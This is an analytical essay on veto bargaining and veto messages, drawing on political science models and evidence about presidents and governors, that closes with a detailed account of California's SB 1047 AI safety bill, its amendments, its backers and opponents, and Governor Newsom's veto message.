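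Suppose voters have an ideal point at 8 and believe there is a 0.3 probability that the governor is the recalcitrant type at 2 rather than the accommodating type at 4. D is then 0.3(6) + 0.7(4) = 4.6. The legislature knows the governor is recalcitrant. It can pass a bill at 4, which will become law, or a bill at 8, which the governor will veto.

The compromise would move the law 4 units towards the legislature. The veto would reveal the governor's type and raise D from 4.6 to 6, a gain of 1.4. If voters would learn nothing from the compromise, the legislature prefers the veto when 4λ_C < 1.4(1 − λ_C), that is, when λ_C is below about 0.26.

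The governor could avoid the blame by signing the bill at 8 and appearing accommodating, which would reduce D from 6 to 4. But a law at 8 is 4 units worse for this governor than the existing law. The governor therefore vetoes the bill if 4λ_P > 2(1 − λ_P), or equivalently if λ_P is above one third. In this example, a blame-game veto occurs only if the governor cares more about policy, relative to reputation, than the legislature does. The full model, which also includes what voters would infer from a signed bill, has the same requirement. But if the difference between the weights is too large, voters learn nothing from the legislature's choice of bill.

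The model predicts more of these vetoes in election years and when voters believe the executive's views are close to their own, since a veto does the most damage when it surprises voters. It also predicts that the executive's popularity will drop after the veto, and Groseclose and McCarty found that presidents' approval ratings did drop after vetoes of major bills. Cameron points out that the model requires voters to pay attention, and most vetoes are obscure.

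The conflict over reputation is most likely when different parties control the two branches, though Cameron and McCarty note that rival factions could have the same conflict. Legislators may also want to impress their own supporters. Cameron and Gibson (2020), in *New Directions in Veto Bargaining*, cite a count of 54 House votes in four years to repeal all or part of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. None had any chance of success while Democrats could block them. One failed bill might have been enough to blame Obama, so Cameron and Gibson suggest that Republicans were also showing their most committed supporters how hard they would work for repeal if they ever had the chance. They call this virtue signalling. Legislators who don't care about the policy wouldn't think it worth wasting so much effort to send the same signal.

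### Did legislators see the vetoes coming?

The political scientist John Gilmour devised a way to test the two explanations against each other in *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*. If vetoes result from uncertainty, informed observers shouldn't be sure of a veto when the bill passes, but they should be if Congress is playing the blame game.

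Gilmour read news reports from the day each bill passed, or soon after, for six Congresses between 1987 and 2000. In all six, the president faced a Congress controlled by the other party. Leaving out minor bills, he found 78 vetoes:

| Expectation when the bill passed | Vetoes |
|---|---|
| Observers called a veto certain or expected it | 30 |
| The president had threatened a veto and showed no sign of wavering | 17 |
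| The president's intentions were uncertain | 13 |
| The bill had two-thirds support, but no override followed | 9 |
| Congress overrode the veto | 6 |
| The veto came as a surprise | 3 |

To test whether these expectations were reliable, he also read the coverage of 86 fairly important and controversial bills that became law. Observers had not called a veto certain for any of them, and only one had passed under a veto threat. So presidents who were still threatening a veto when a bill passed were almost never bluffing.

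Gilmour concluded that uncertainty explains few vetoes of important bills. He argued that presidents can't easily hide their positions, because they constantly state their positions in public and would offend their supporters by changing them. He counted 28 of the vetoes as likely blame-game cases, on issues such as abortion, trade and family leave.

The test is good evidence that a veto rarely surprises Congress at the last moment, but weaker evidence for the blame game. By Gilmour's own count, 19 of the 47 expected or threatened vetoes don't look like attempts to embarrass the president. Several were of spending bills that Republicans passed in 1995 and did not want Clinton to veto. Gilmour thinks the new majority may have overestimated its power. News reports from the day of passage also can't show what legislators knew months earlier, when they were writing the bill. And even when legislators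 are certain that a president will veto one bill, they may not know how much weaker the next one has to be.

Gilmour applied the same test to 12 veto chains from Eisenhower's presidency to Clinton's. Observers had expected both vetoes in seven chains, and in four others they were unsure about at least one veto. In the remaining chain, President Nixon vetoed a bill that his officials had indicated he would accept. But Gilmour counted only chains in which a president vetoed two bills on the same subject. That excludes every case in which Congress learned enough from one veto to write an acceptable bill, and it would exclude the chain from SB 1047 to SB 53.

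Cameron found only five clear blame-game vetoes between 1945 and 1992. He and Gilmour disagree partly because they define these vetoes differently. Cameron's criteria, which Cameron and Gibson describe as strict, required a prominent veto shortly before a presidential election, followed by a hopeless override attempt. Gilmour required only an expected veto on an issue that could hurt the president. In 2012, Cameron still called vetoes aimed at an audience "rather special events", but said he would give them close attention if he were rewriting his book. Both kinds of veto clearly occur, so explaining a particular veto requires looking at that bill's history.

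### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different about the bills in a chain and the circumstances around them.

| Evidence | If the cause is uncertainty | If the cause is blame |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations when the first bill passes | Observers disagree or are unsure | Observers expect a veto |
| Timing | Fewer vetoes of important bills at the end of a session | More vetoes in election years |
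| The next bill | Usually weaker | Much the same |
| Votes on the next bill | Some former opponents support it | The two sides barely change |

The content of the next bill is the easiest evidence to observe, but it can be misleading. Gilmour describes a strategy in which Congress first passes an uncompromising bill to create an issue for voters, then passes a milder one that the president will sign. The milder bill looks like a concession by legislators who had misjudged the president. Clinton vetoed two versions of welfare reform before signing a third in 1996. Cameron and Gibson treat that law as a product of repeated bargaining. Gilmour treats the vetoes as clear blame-game politics and thinks Republicans compromised once they decided that they would rather have a law than an issue.

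An unchanged bill is better evidence of blame, but it isn't proof. A legislature that expects many more chances may insist on the same terms, as in the example where it offered 8 twice. Cameron's model of overrides also predicts an unchanged bill, because legislators who narrowly lost an override vote may hope to win the next one. That hope is more realistic in Congress than in California.

The reason for a veto is clearest when the bill's content and people's expectations support the same explanation. In 1959, Congress passed a housing bill without any clear threat from President Eisenhower. He vetoed it, vetoed a scaled-back version, and signed the bill after Congress scaled it back again. Gilmour accepts this as a likely case of uncertainty. Family leave is the standard example of blame. In 1990 and 1992, Democrats passed bills requiring employers to grant it, although President George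 H. W. Bush had threatened to veto both. He did so, the second time shortly before a presidential election. Democrats campaigned on the issue, won the presidency and enacted family leave in 1993.

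## What can a governor's stated reasons tell the people who draft the next bill?

A veto message gives drafters the governor's reasons for rejecting a bill. These reasons are more detailed than the veto itself but less trustworthy, because governors know that legislators will read them before writing the next bill. An accommodating governor can gain by seeming harder to satisfy, and exaggerating objections is less risky than vetoing a bill, which might leave the old law in place.

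### How much can free talk convey?

Matthews (1989), in *Veto Threats*, worked out how much an executive can communicate in this position. His model adds a statement to the start of the basic game:

1. The governor, who alone knows their own ideal point, makes a statement. It costs nothing and binds nobody.
2. The legislature revises its beliefs about the governor and passes a bill.
3. The governor signs or vetoes the bill.

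Suppose the existing law is at 0, the legislature is at 10 and an override is impossible. The governor's ideal point is equally likely to be 10, 6, 4 or 2. If the governor says nothing, the legislature's best bill is at 8, with an expected utility of −4. If statements do carry information, the outcome is:

| Governor's ideal point | Strictest bill the governor would sign | Statement | Bill the legislature passes | Governor's decision |
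|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | "Acceptable" | 10 | Signs |
| 6 | 12 | Veto threat | 8 | Signs |
| 4 | 8 | Veto threat | 8 | Signs |
| 2 | 4 | Veto threat | 8 | Vetoes |

The governor at 10 has no reason to threaten a veto, because that would weaken a bill this governor likes. The governor at 6 is bluffing. This governor would sign a bill at 10 but prefers one at 8, and the bluff works because the governors at 4 and 2 would veto a bill at 10. The legislature knows that some threats are bluffs but still does better by heeding them, since its expected utility rises from −4 to −3.5.

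As Matthews points out, only the compromise is ever vetoed in this model. The legislature passes its favourite bill only after hearing that it is acceptable. A veto therefore doesn't show that legislators ignored an earlier threat, because they may have responded to it but conceded too little.

A governor can credibly tell the legislature that a bill is acceptable or that it needs concessions, but not how large the concessions need to be. Matthews proved that statements can lead to at most two different bills, the legislature's favourite and one compromise. Suppose a mild threat led to a bill at 8 and a severe one to a bill at 4. Only a governor with an ideal point of 6 or more would make the mild threat, since anyone lower would prefer the bill at 4. But a governor at 6 or more would sign anything up to 12, so the legislature would respond to the mild threat by passing a bill at 10, without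 conceding anything.

Legislators may learn nothing from a governor's stated reasons. If they ignore everything the governor says, the governor has no reason to choose words carefully, and legislators are then right to ignore them. Cameron and McCarty add that talk conveys information only if some possible governors prefer the legislature's favourite bill to the compromise.

That condition is a problem for veto messages. Matthews modelled threats made before a bill passes, whereas a veto message comes after the governor has rejected one. Suppose the legislature has concluded from the veto of a bill at 10 that the governor's preferred policy is at either 4 or 2. A governor at 4 wants the next bill to be at 4, and a governor at 2 would sign nothing stricter than 4, so both would make whatever statement led to a bill at 4. If policy ran along a single scale, the legislature would learn nothing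 from the message that it had not already learned from the veto.

But real bills have many provisions, and a veto message can identify the ones that caused the veto. *The Item Veto's Sting* (Brown 2012) describes a $3.3 billion military bill that President Ford vetoed because one clause required advance notice to Congress of base closings. Congress changed that clause and left the spending alone, and Ford signed the new bill. Congress could not have known from the veto alone whether to cut the spending or change the clause.

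A governor also has less reason to lie about which provision is worst than about how much must change. If the legislature will give up only one provision, the governor wants it to be the one the governor dislikes most. The governor may still object to several provisions when removing one would be enough, or hide the real objection if it would be unpopular. Cameron and McCarty call it an open question how much bargaining changes when it covers several issues and one side is trying to signal its preferences.

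### What makes a message more credible?

Legislators have more reason to believe a governor's statement if going back on it would hurt the governor. *Circumventing Formal Structure through Commitment* (Ingberman and Yao, 1991) showed that presidents who can make "clear-cut" commitments can offset the advantage Congress gets from writing the bill. In the earlier example, the governor promised to sign only their ideal bill, at 4. When breaking that promise did the same damage however large the breach, the legislature moved its bill from 8 to 5.

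A vaguer promise is less effective. Suppose the damage from breaking it grows by 1 unit for each unit between the bill and the promise. The governor would then sign a bill at 6, because 2 units of damage and 2 units of distance add up to no more than the 4 units the governor would lose by vetoing it. Drafters should therefore take "I will veto any bill with this clause" more seriously than "I have concerns about this clause". Presidents' records fit this advice. In the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations*, vetoes followed threats made in the president's own name more often than they followed threats with weaker wording.

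Legislators also remember whether an executive carried out earlier veto threats. Jarvis found that after President Eisenhower failed to follow through on a threat in 1958, Congress revived proposals it had dropped because of his earlier threats, and he needed several vetoes to restore his credibility. In 1994, President Clinton promised Congress that he would veto any health bill that did not guarantee coverage for every American, but by summer he was backing a much weaker plan. Jarvis thinks this helped convince Republicans, who won control of Congress that November, that they could safely challenge his threats.

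Jarvis distinguishes this reputation for following through from a reputation for holding particular views. Legislators may know exactly what an executive dislikes and still doubt that the executive will veto it. A veto removes much of that doubt, so a governor who has just vetoed a bill is more believable when threatening to veto its successor, even if the veto message gives incomplete reasons.

Ingberman and Yao's theory depends on voters punishing an executive who backs down from a veto threat, but voters could also punish one who carries it out. Rice and Kernell (2019), in *Presidents' Vetoes and Audience Costs*, collected 36 questions from national polls about whether a president should carry out a threat to veto a particular bill. On average, 39 percent of respondents were in favour and 48 percent against. On the 15 questions that could be broken down by party, support averaged 54 percent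 among members of the president's party and 29 percent among members of the other.

Presidents lose that protection when they oppose their own party's bill. In a 1999 poll, 51 percent of Democrats wanted Clinton to veto a large Republican tax cut, but only 26 percent wanted him to veto a smaller Democratic one. The difference in the size of the tax cuts may explain part of the gap, and this was the only survey Rice and Kernell had that named the president's party as a bill's sponsor. If governors face similar reactions, they need to explain a veto more fully when the bill comes from their own party.

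### Four things a veto message can do

Drafters aren't the only readers of a veto message, and a governor may write it for several purposes:

- **Reveal preferences.** The governor indicates which parts of the bill caused the veto, as Ford did with the clause on base closings.
- **Justify the decision to voters.** The governor chooses reasons that will sound good in public. McCarty (2002), in *Presidential Vetoes in the Early Republic*, reports a view among scholars that the constitutional objections in early veto messages were often window dressing for disagreements about policy.
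- **Name acceptable terms.** The governor promises to sign a bill that meets stated conditions. Ali and colleagues quote a presidential veto message that promised a signature if Congress fixed the problems it listed. A promise like this is costly to break in public, so it is more informative than a list of complaints.
- **Delegate the terms to a third party.** The governor asks an expert panel, for example, to recommend what the law should contain, as Newsom did after vetoing SB 1047.

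A panel that the governor asks for advice has less reason than the governor to seem hard to please, and the governor would find it awkward to reject that advice. But the governor usually chooses the panel's members, and they may not know what the governor would sign. A governor may also appoint a panel to postpone a decision.

Each purpose predicts something different about the next bill:

| Purpose of the message | What to expect in the next bill |
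|---|---|
| Reveal preferences | The author weakens or removes the provisions that the governor criticised and keeps most of the others |
| Justify the decision | The changes match the stated reasons poorly, and the governor may sign a bill that leaves some objections unanswered |
| Name acceptable terms | The author makes the listed changes and few others, and the governor signs |
| Delegate the terms | The author waits for the panel and follows its advice, even on points missing from the message |

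A close match between the veto message and the next bill is weaker evidence of what caused the veto than it seems, because a cautious author may fix everything the governor criticised, including objections the governor would have dropped. It is more informative when the author keeps a criticised provision and the governor signs anyway, because this shows that the objection wasn't enough to cause a veto by itself. Removing a provision that the governor never mentioned suggests that the author learned about the governor's wishes some other way or was responding to someone else.

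### Do legislators change bills after a threat?

Most of the evidence concerns veto threats by presidents before a bill passes. In *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000) studied 443 bills that Congress sent to presidents between 1945 and 1992, leaving out minor ones. They recorded whether the president had threatened a veto, whether Congress then changed the parts the president had objected to, and what the president did with the resulting bill.

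| Congress's response to the threat | Bills | Signed | Vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concessions | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| Some concessions | 63 | 27 | 36 |
| Everything the president asked for | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Congress made concessions on 73 of the 106 threatened bills in the sample, which overrepresents vetoes because Cameron and colleagues deliberately included every non-minor veto but only some of the bills that presidents signed. They corrected for this and estimated that presidents signed about 53 percent of threatened bills after getting only part of what they wanted.

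Those signatures count against Ingberman and Yao's model, in which presidents always keep their commitments. They fit Matthews's model, in which presidents use threats to start bargaining towards a compromise. Cameron and colleagues concluded that Matthews's model did better overall, although it couldn't explain every threat that won no concessions. Drafters can often get a bill signed by meeting only some of a president's objections.

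The absence of a veto threat is less reassuring. In the same data, 93 of the 162 vetoed bills had drawn no recorded threat, although Cameron summarises the theory as "silence implies consent". Most of these 93 were ordinary bills, but 8 of the 26 vetoed landmark bills had drawn no threat either.

Congress might have made a concession even without a veto threat, so the best studies compare provisions that presidents threatened with similar ones that they did not. In *Veto Rhetoric and Legislative Riders*, Hassell and Kernell (2016) did this for a sample of 989 riders, which are extra provisions attached to annual spending bills, from 1985 to 2008. They estimated that a threat raised a rider's chance of removal from 18 to 58 percent. In *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, Guenther and Kernell examined every threatened bill that passed between 1985 and 2016. They found that Congress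 left out about half of the threatened provisions, a much larger share than of comparable provisions that were not threatened.

Presidents choose which provisions to threaten, so part of the difference could come from their choosing ones that were already unlikely to survive. But 40 percentage points is a large gap for selection alone to explain.

These threats are also unusually specific. They come from formal statements that the White House sends to Congress about pending bills. Kernell explains in *Veto Rhetoric* that every such threat includes alternative provisions or wording that would allow the president to sign. Because each threat is a counter-offer, the results are better evidence about messages that include acceptable terms than about messages that contain only objections.

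Congress responds differently to different veto threats. Jarvis counts 54 bills that Clinton threatened to veto. Congress gave in completely on 16, by fixing the problem or dropping the bill, compromised on 14, and stood firm on 24, of which Clinton vetoed 22. In 1995, Republicans ignored his threats on the budget but gave him nearly everything he wanted on a telecommunications bill. Jarvis's explanation is that the industry wanted a law, whereas many Republicans expected a budget veto to help them politically.

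Meeting a stated objection doesn't always end the bargaining. In 1996, Republicans dropped the part of an immigration bill that Clinton had objected to most, and two days later the White House asked for more changes. Congress made further concessions and got its law. Clinton may have been hiding objections or taking advantage of Republicans who clearly wanted a bill, and drafters would have had trouble telling which.

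None of this directly tests veto messages. Cameron and colleagues left out bills that Congress passed again after a veto, because the veto itself could affect the credibility of later threats. Studies of veto chains show that successor bills usually move towards the president's position, but this could happen whether or not drafters followed the reasons in the message.

### How far does this apply to governors?

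There is much less evidence on governors, and the main studies address different questions. *Why Do Governors Issue Vetoes?* (Klarner and Karch, 2008) analysed 48 states from 1971 to 2002 and found that a governor's formal powers, the party balance in the legislature and the electoral cycle explained vetoes better than governors' individual characteristics. These findings help predict when governors will veto bills, but not what they would accept in a later bill.

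Kousser and Phillips, in *The Power of American Governors*, tracked 1,088 proposals from governors' annual addresses in 28 states. Legislatures passed 41 percent and enacted a compromise on another 18 percent. Governors did better on budgets than on other policies, because a legislature has to pass a budget but can ignore a policy request and keep the existing law. These success rates don't carry over to veto messages, which explain what a governor wanted to stop rather than enact. The book does treat the ability to make credible veto threats as part of a governor's political capital, along with popularity and time left in office.

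State legislatures may also not respond as the theory predicts. Birkhead, Harden and Windett (2023) tested a standard bargaining model on governors' COVID-19 executive orders and the bills that legislatures considered in response. Governors acted roughly as the model predicted, but legislatures did not, and party and ideology explained their behaviour better. Emergency orders are very different from vetoes, but the study is relevant here because it covers how legislatures respond to governors.

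Presidents and governors differ in several ways that affect how much drafters can learn from a message. The studies of riders found that veto threats had little or no effect in the House of Representatives and worked mainly in the Senate, where they made filibusters more likely (a filibuster lets a minority block a vote by prolonging debate). A minority in California's legislature has no comparable power over ordinary bills, so a threat there has to work by changing what the majority wants to pass.

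A veto message may also be out of date by the time drafters can respond to it. Congress can often answer a president's objections within months, but a California bill vetoed in the second year of a session can't return until the next session. By then, elections, new technology or a panel's report may have changed what the governor wants.

Governors in 44 states, including California, can veto individual spending items, which makes some veto messages unnecessary. Brown argues that this power strengthens governors by forcing legislatures to bargain over each issue separately. In California it doesn't cover the text of an AI safety bill, so the closest a governor can come to striking one provision is to name it in a veto message and wait for a new bill.

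The biggest difference from the presidential record may be that one party controls both branches in California. *Introduction to SAPs* reports that Clinton issued no written veto threats in 1993 and 1994, when Democrats controlled Congress. George W. Bush issued 32 in 2003 and 2004, under a Republican Congress, and vetoed nothing. Newsom has vetoed many bills from a legislature run by his own party, so the presidential record may be a poor guide to California. Allies can also settle their differences in private. A bill's author who talks to the governor's staff may learn far more from them than from the veto message, and outsiders who have only the message can easily overestimate its influence on the next bill.

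## What did SB 1047 require, and why was it vetoed?

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wrote mostly about which AI models the bill covered. He wrote very little about what their developers would have had to do, although Wiener had spent months changing those duties to win over the bill's opponents.

### What developers would have had to do

SB 1047 applied to developers of covered models, defined as those exceeding both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) estimated that the operations threshold was about ten times the computing power used for any existing model. The bill would therefore initially have covered only models that companies had not yet built.

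A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) would have counted as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated both computing thresholds every year. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

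The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), set three main duties for the period before training. A developer had to:

- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers;
- be able to shut the model down promptly;
- write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms, how it would guard against them and when it would shut the model down.

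The developer had to publish the protocol, leaving out only trade secrets, confidential information and details that could endanger the public. Senior staff had to make sure the developer followed it.

The shutdown requirement, which the press called a "kill switch", covered training and any copies of the model the developer controlled, but not copies other people had downloaded. The final bill did not explicitly give any official the power to order a shutdown, though the attorney general could have asked a court to order one.

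Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer also had to take reasonable care to add safeguards and make the model's actions traceable. Separately, the bill banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As worded, the ban made no exception for a developer who had been careful but misjudged the risk.

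Other duties continued after release. The bill required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior executive had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The developer had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a failure of its controls, that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

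The whistleblower rules would have protected employees who told the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner about a violation, or about an unreasonable risk even if the company had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks would have had the same protection, and developers would have had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

### Computing providers, the attorney general and the new board

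Some of the bill's duties applied to companies that rent out computing power from clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the bill required the operator to record the customer's identity and means of payment, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's resources.

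The attorney general could have sued developers for damages, including punitive damages, and for civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The attorney general could have sought penalties only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, but could have asked for an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) without showing either. A company that failed to publish its protocol might therefore have faced a court order but no fine. Developers also could not have used contracts to pass their liability on to customers.

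A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the agency's thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation, and could have removed them at will. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but required only a plan for it, and only if the legislature set aside money.

### The bill got stricter before it got weaker

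Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024. The 20 March version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no cost threshold. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any other model likely to perform about as well. By June, the bill included the $100 million cost threshold and no longer covered models based on performance alone.

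The March version also exempted developers from most of the bill's duties if, before training a model, they certified under penalty of perjury that they could reasonably exclude the possibility of it having a hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that companies could not know this about a model that did not exist yet. In June, the Assembly committee accepted that the timing made no sense, but it removed the exemption instead of making it easier to get, so every developer of a covered model would have to follow the full rules.

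The same committee made two other provisions stricter. Under the earlier text, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee thought this might only require them to try, so it substituted an outright ban. It also made audits mandatory, and from 2028 a developer would need an auditor's certificate before releasing a model. The final bill required audits from 2026 but no longer made release depend on a certificate.

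In June, however, the committee limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control. Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and modify, had feared that they would have to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers. The Chamber of Commerce had raised the same concern.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

The largest concessions came on 15 August, in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic (2024), the company that makes the Claude models, had written to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, offering to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. It argued mainly that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked best, so the state should not enforce detailed standards before any harm had occurred. It proposed instead that companies write and publish their own safety plans,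 and that a court could consider how good a plan had been if a catastrophe followed.

Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, listed the August changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Most of the important changes at least partly matched a request in Anthropic's letter.

| Subject | Before August | Final bill | Who had asked for a change |
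|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | The developer had to take reasonable care, and a court would consider the quality of its protocol | Anthropic |
| Penalties | Available without any harm | Available only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic and others worried about premature enforcement |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, overseen by a larger Board of Frontier Models | Anthropic and others worried about bureaucracy |
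| Compliance statements | Signed under penalty of perjury | No new criminal penalty | Anthropic |
| Safety protocols | Sent in full to the new division | Published with redactions | Anthropic |
| Testing | Specific tests chosen before training | Tests recorded before release | Anthropic |
| Fine-tuning | No minimum cost | More than $10 million | Anthropic and open-source developers |
| Prices | Uniform public prices for covered models and large computing clusters | No rule | Anthropic, start-ups and larger companies |

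The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" mattered because it shifted the standard from the result to the developer's conduct. If a company ran every test a sensible expert would have recommended and still missed a danger, it could argue that it had taken reasonable care, but it would have had more trouble arguing that its protocol had provided reasonable assurance.

The final bill still allowed some enforcement before harm occurred, through injunctions. The spring drafts had allowed injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent threat, but the final bill dropped that condition. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the attorney general would still have had to meet a demanding standard.

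Legislators adopted only some of the changes Anthropic wanted. It had asked them to remove the rules for computing providers, to allow 15 days instead of 72 hours for incident reports, and to narrow the whistleblower protections to employees' reports about their company's own protocol. The final bill kept the computing-provider rules and the 72-hour deadline unchanged and made only small concessions on the whistleblower protections.

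On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. It believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but said it was not certain. Supporters and journalists sometimes counted the letter as an endorsement, which slightly overstates Anthropic's support.

Wiener made these concessions before the veto, but he may not have made them to avoid one. In the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), the political scientist Christian Grose said that some of the changes might make the bill more likely to pass. The bill still needed a majority in the Assembly at that point, so the amendments alone don't show whether Wiener was trying to win votes or avoid a veto.

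### Who was for it and who was against it

The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, supported it, as did Elon Musk, former OpenAI employees and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. According to LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill*, Wiener said the bill would write into law the safety testing companies had already promised to do.

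OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. The Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) announced a joint letter from eight technology, business and policy groups. That letter, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), acknowledged that supporters had made amendments in good faith, but objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse", which no amendment to the audit rules or penalties could have changed. Meta, which gives away its Llama models, was nearly as hard to satisfy. Its state policy manager called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix".

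Opposition from Democrats in Congress was more unusual. On 15 August, eight House members from California wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill if it passed. They were Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Scott Peters. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reports that they argued developers could not reasonably control everything users did with open-source software. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, also opposed the bill.

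Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) sent a second letter, this time to the Speaker of the Assembly. They argued that the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to support such a restrictive law, that the bill focused on speculative rather than demonstrable misuse, and that Congress should handle the subject. But they liked the whistleblower protections, CalCompute and the new public reporting rules.

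These Democrats gave Newsom political cover, which is especially useful to a governor who vetoes a bill from their own party.

### What Newsom had said before the veto

While the bill was in the legislature, Newsom gave Wiener little indication of what changes would win his signature. In late May, he told an AI event in San Francisco that California could put itself in a "perilous position" by over-regulating. White (2024), in the Politico report *Gavin Newsom warns against perils of over-regulating AI*, took this as a signal to Democrats who were advancing dozens of AI bills. The warning was about AI regulation in general and included no demand that Wiener could have met by changing a particular clause. In August, a spokesperson said only that the governor would evaluate SB 1047 on its merits if it reached him.

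Newsom became more specific about his concerns on 17 September, almost three weeks after the bill passed, when legislators could no longer change it in response. He worried about a "chilling effect", particularly in the open-source community, and said he did not want California to lose its dominance of the industry. According to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024), he was also weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and he described some other AI bills on his desk as "more surgical".

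Newsom also presented himself as undecided. In the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), he called SB 1047 one of those bills where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". In models of veto bargaining, the governor at least knows what he will accept. If Newsom meant what he said, he did not know, so Wiener could hardly have known in August.

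### The reasons in the veto message

Newsom's message of 29 September runs to three pages and contains five separable objections.

Size and cost are the wrong test for deciding which models to regulate. Newsom asked whether a law should depend on the computing power behind a model or on the system's actual risks. In June, the Assembly committee had recognized that smaller models might one day become dangerous and that models above the threshold might turn out to be harmless, so it wanted regulators to be able to change the computing threshold. But Newsom was right about the limit, because even with that power regulators could never have applied the bill to a model that cost less than $100 million to train.

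**The bill could create a false sense of security.** The public might assume that a law on large models had dealt with the problem when, according to the first objection, smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

Newsom complained that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It would have covered a large model that answered customers' questions but not a small one that helped run a power grid. The law firm Covington & Burling compared Newsom's approach to that of Colorado's SB 205, which also regulates AI according to risk.

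It is odd to object that a bill about catastrophes ignores how a model is deployed, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it only for customer service. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported SB 1047, argued on thezvi that people can put a general-purpose model to almost any use once it is available, so only its developer is in a position to prevent the worst uses.

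**Newsom objected that the bill lacked evidence and flexibility.** He wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, but he did not say what it would have to find for him to sign a bill. His complaint about flexibility is weaker. Although the release ban, deadlines and cost threshold were fixed, SB 1047 let each company write its own protocol and had the state update the other thresholds and the guidance every year.

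**The bill could hold back innovation.** This had been Newsom's main worry in September, but he gave it only a few phrases in the veto message.

Wiener would have had to answer these objections in different and partly conflicting ways. He could have answered the first two by covering more models in a new bill, but that would probably have made the worry about innovation worse. Answering the third would have required a different kind of law, and answering the fourth might have required waiting.

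### What Newsom endorsed and what he left out

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe to act. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and called for proactive guardrails and severe, enforceable consequences for "bad actors". He also rejected the argument that only the federal government should act, and said a California-only approach might well be justified. He disagreed with Lofgren and Eshoo on that point, although his demand for evidence closely resembled theirs.

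He never mentioned liability, the duty of reasonable care or the attorney general's power to sue. This is the most striking omission, since the lawsuits made SB 1047 a liability-focused bill and were central to Anthropic's negotiations. The phrase about bad actors leaves his position on liability unclear. It could mean developers who neglect safety, or only people who misuse a model, whom the Chamber of Commerce had wanted to hold liable instead.

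Newsom also did not mention audits, shutdown, incident reports, whistleblowers, CalCompute or open-source models in the message. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models and the rules for computing providers when he summarised the bill, but did not criticise either. He may have accepted these provisions, or he may have decided against the bill for other reasons and seen no need to discuss them.

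### Were these the real reasons?

Many supporters doubted that Newsom vetoed the bill because it covered too few companies. Mowshowitz found that reason absurd from a governor who had just warned of a chilling effect, and doubted that a broader bill would have had a better chance. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry". Facebook and Google had spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, but this total covered dozens of other policies as well as SB 1047, so it is weak evidence that their lobbying led to the veto.

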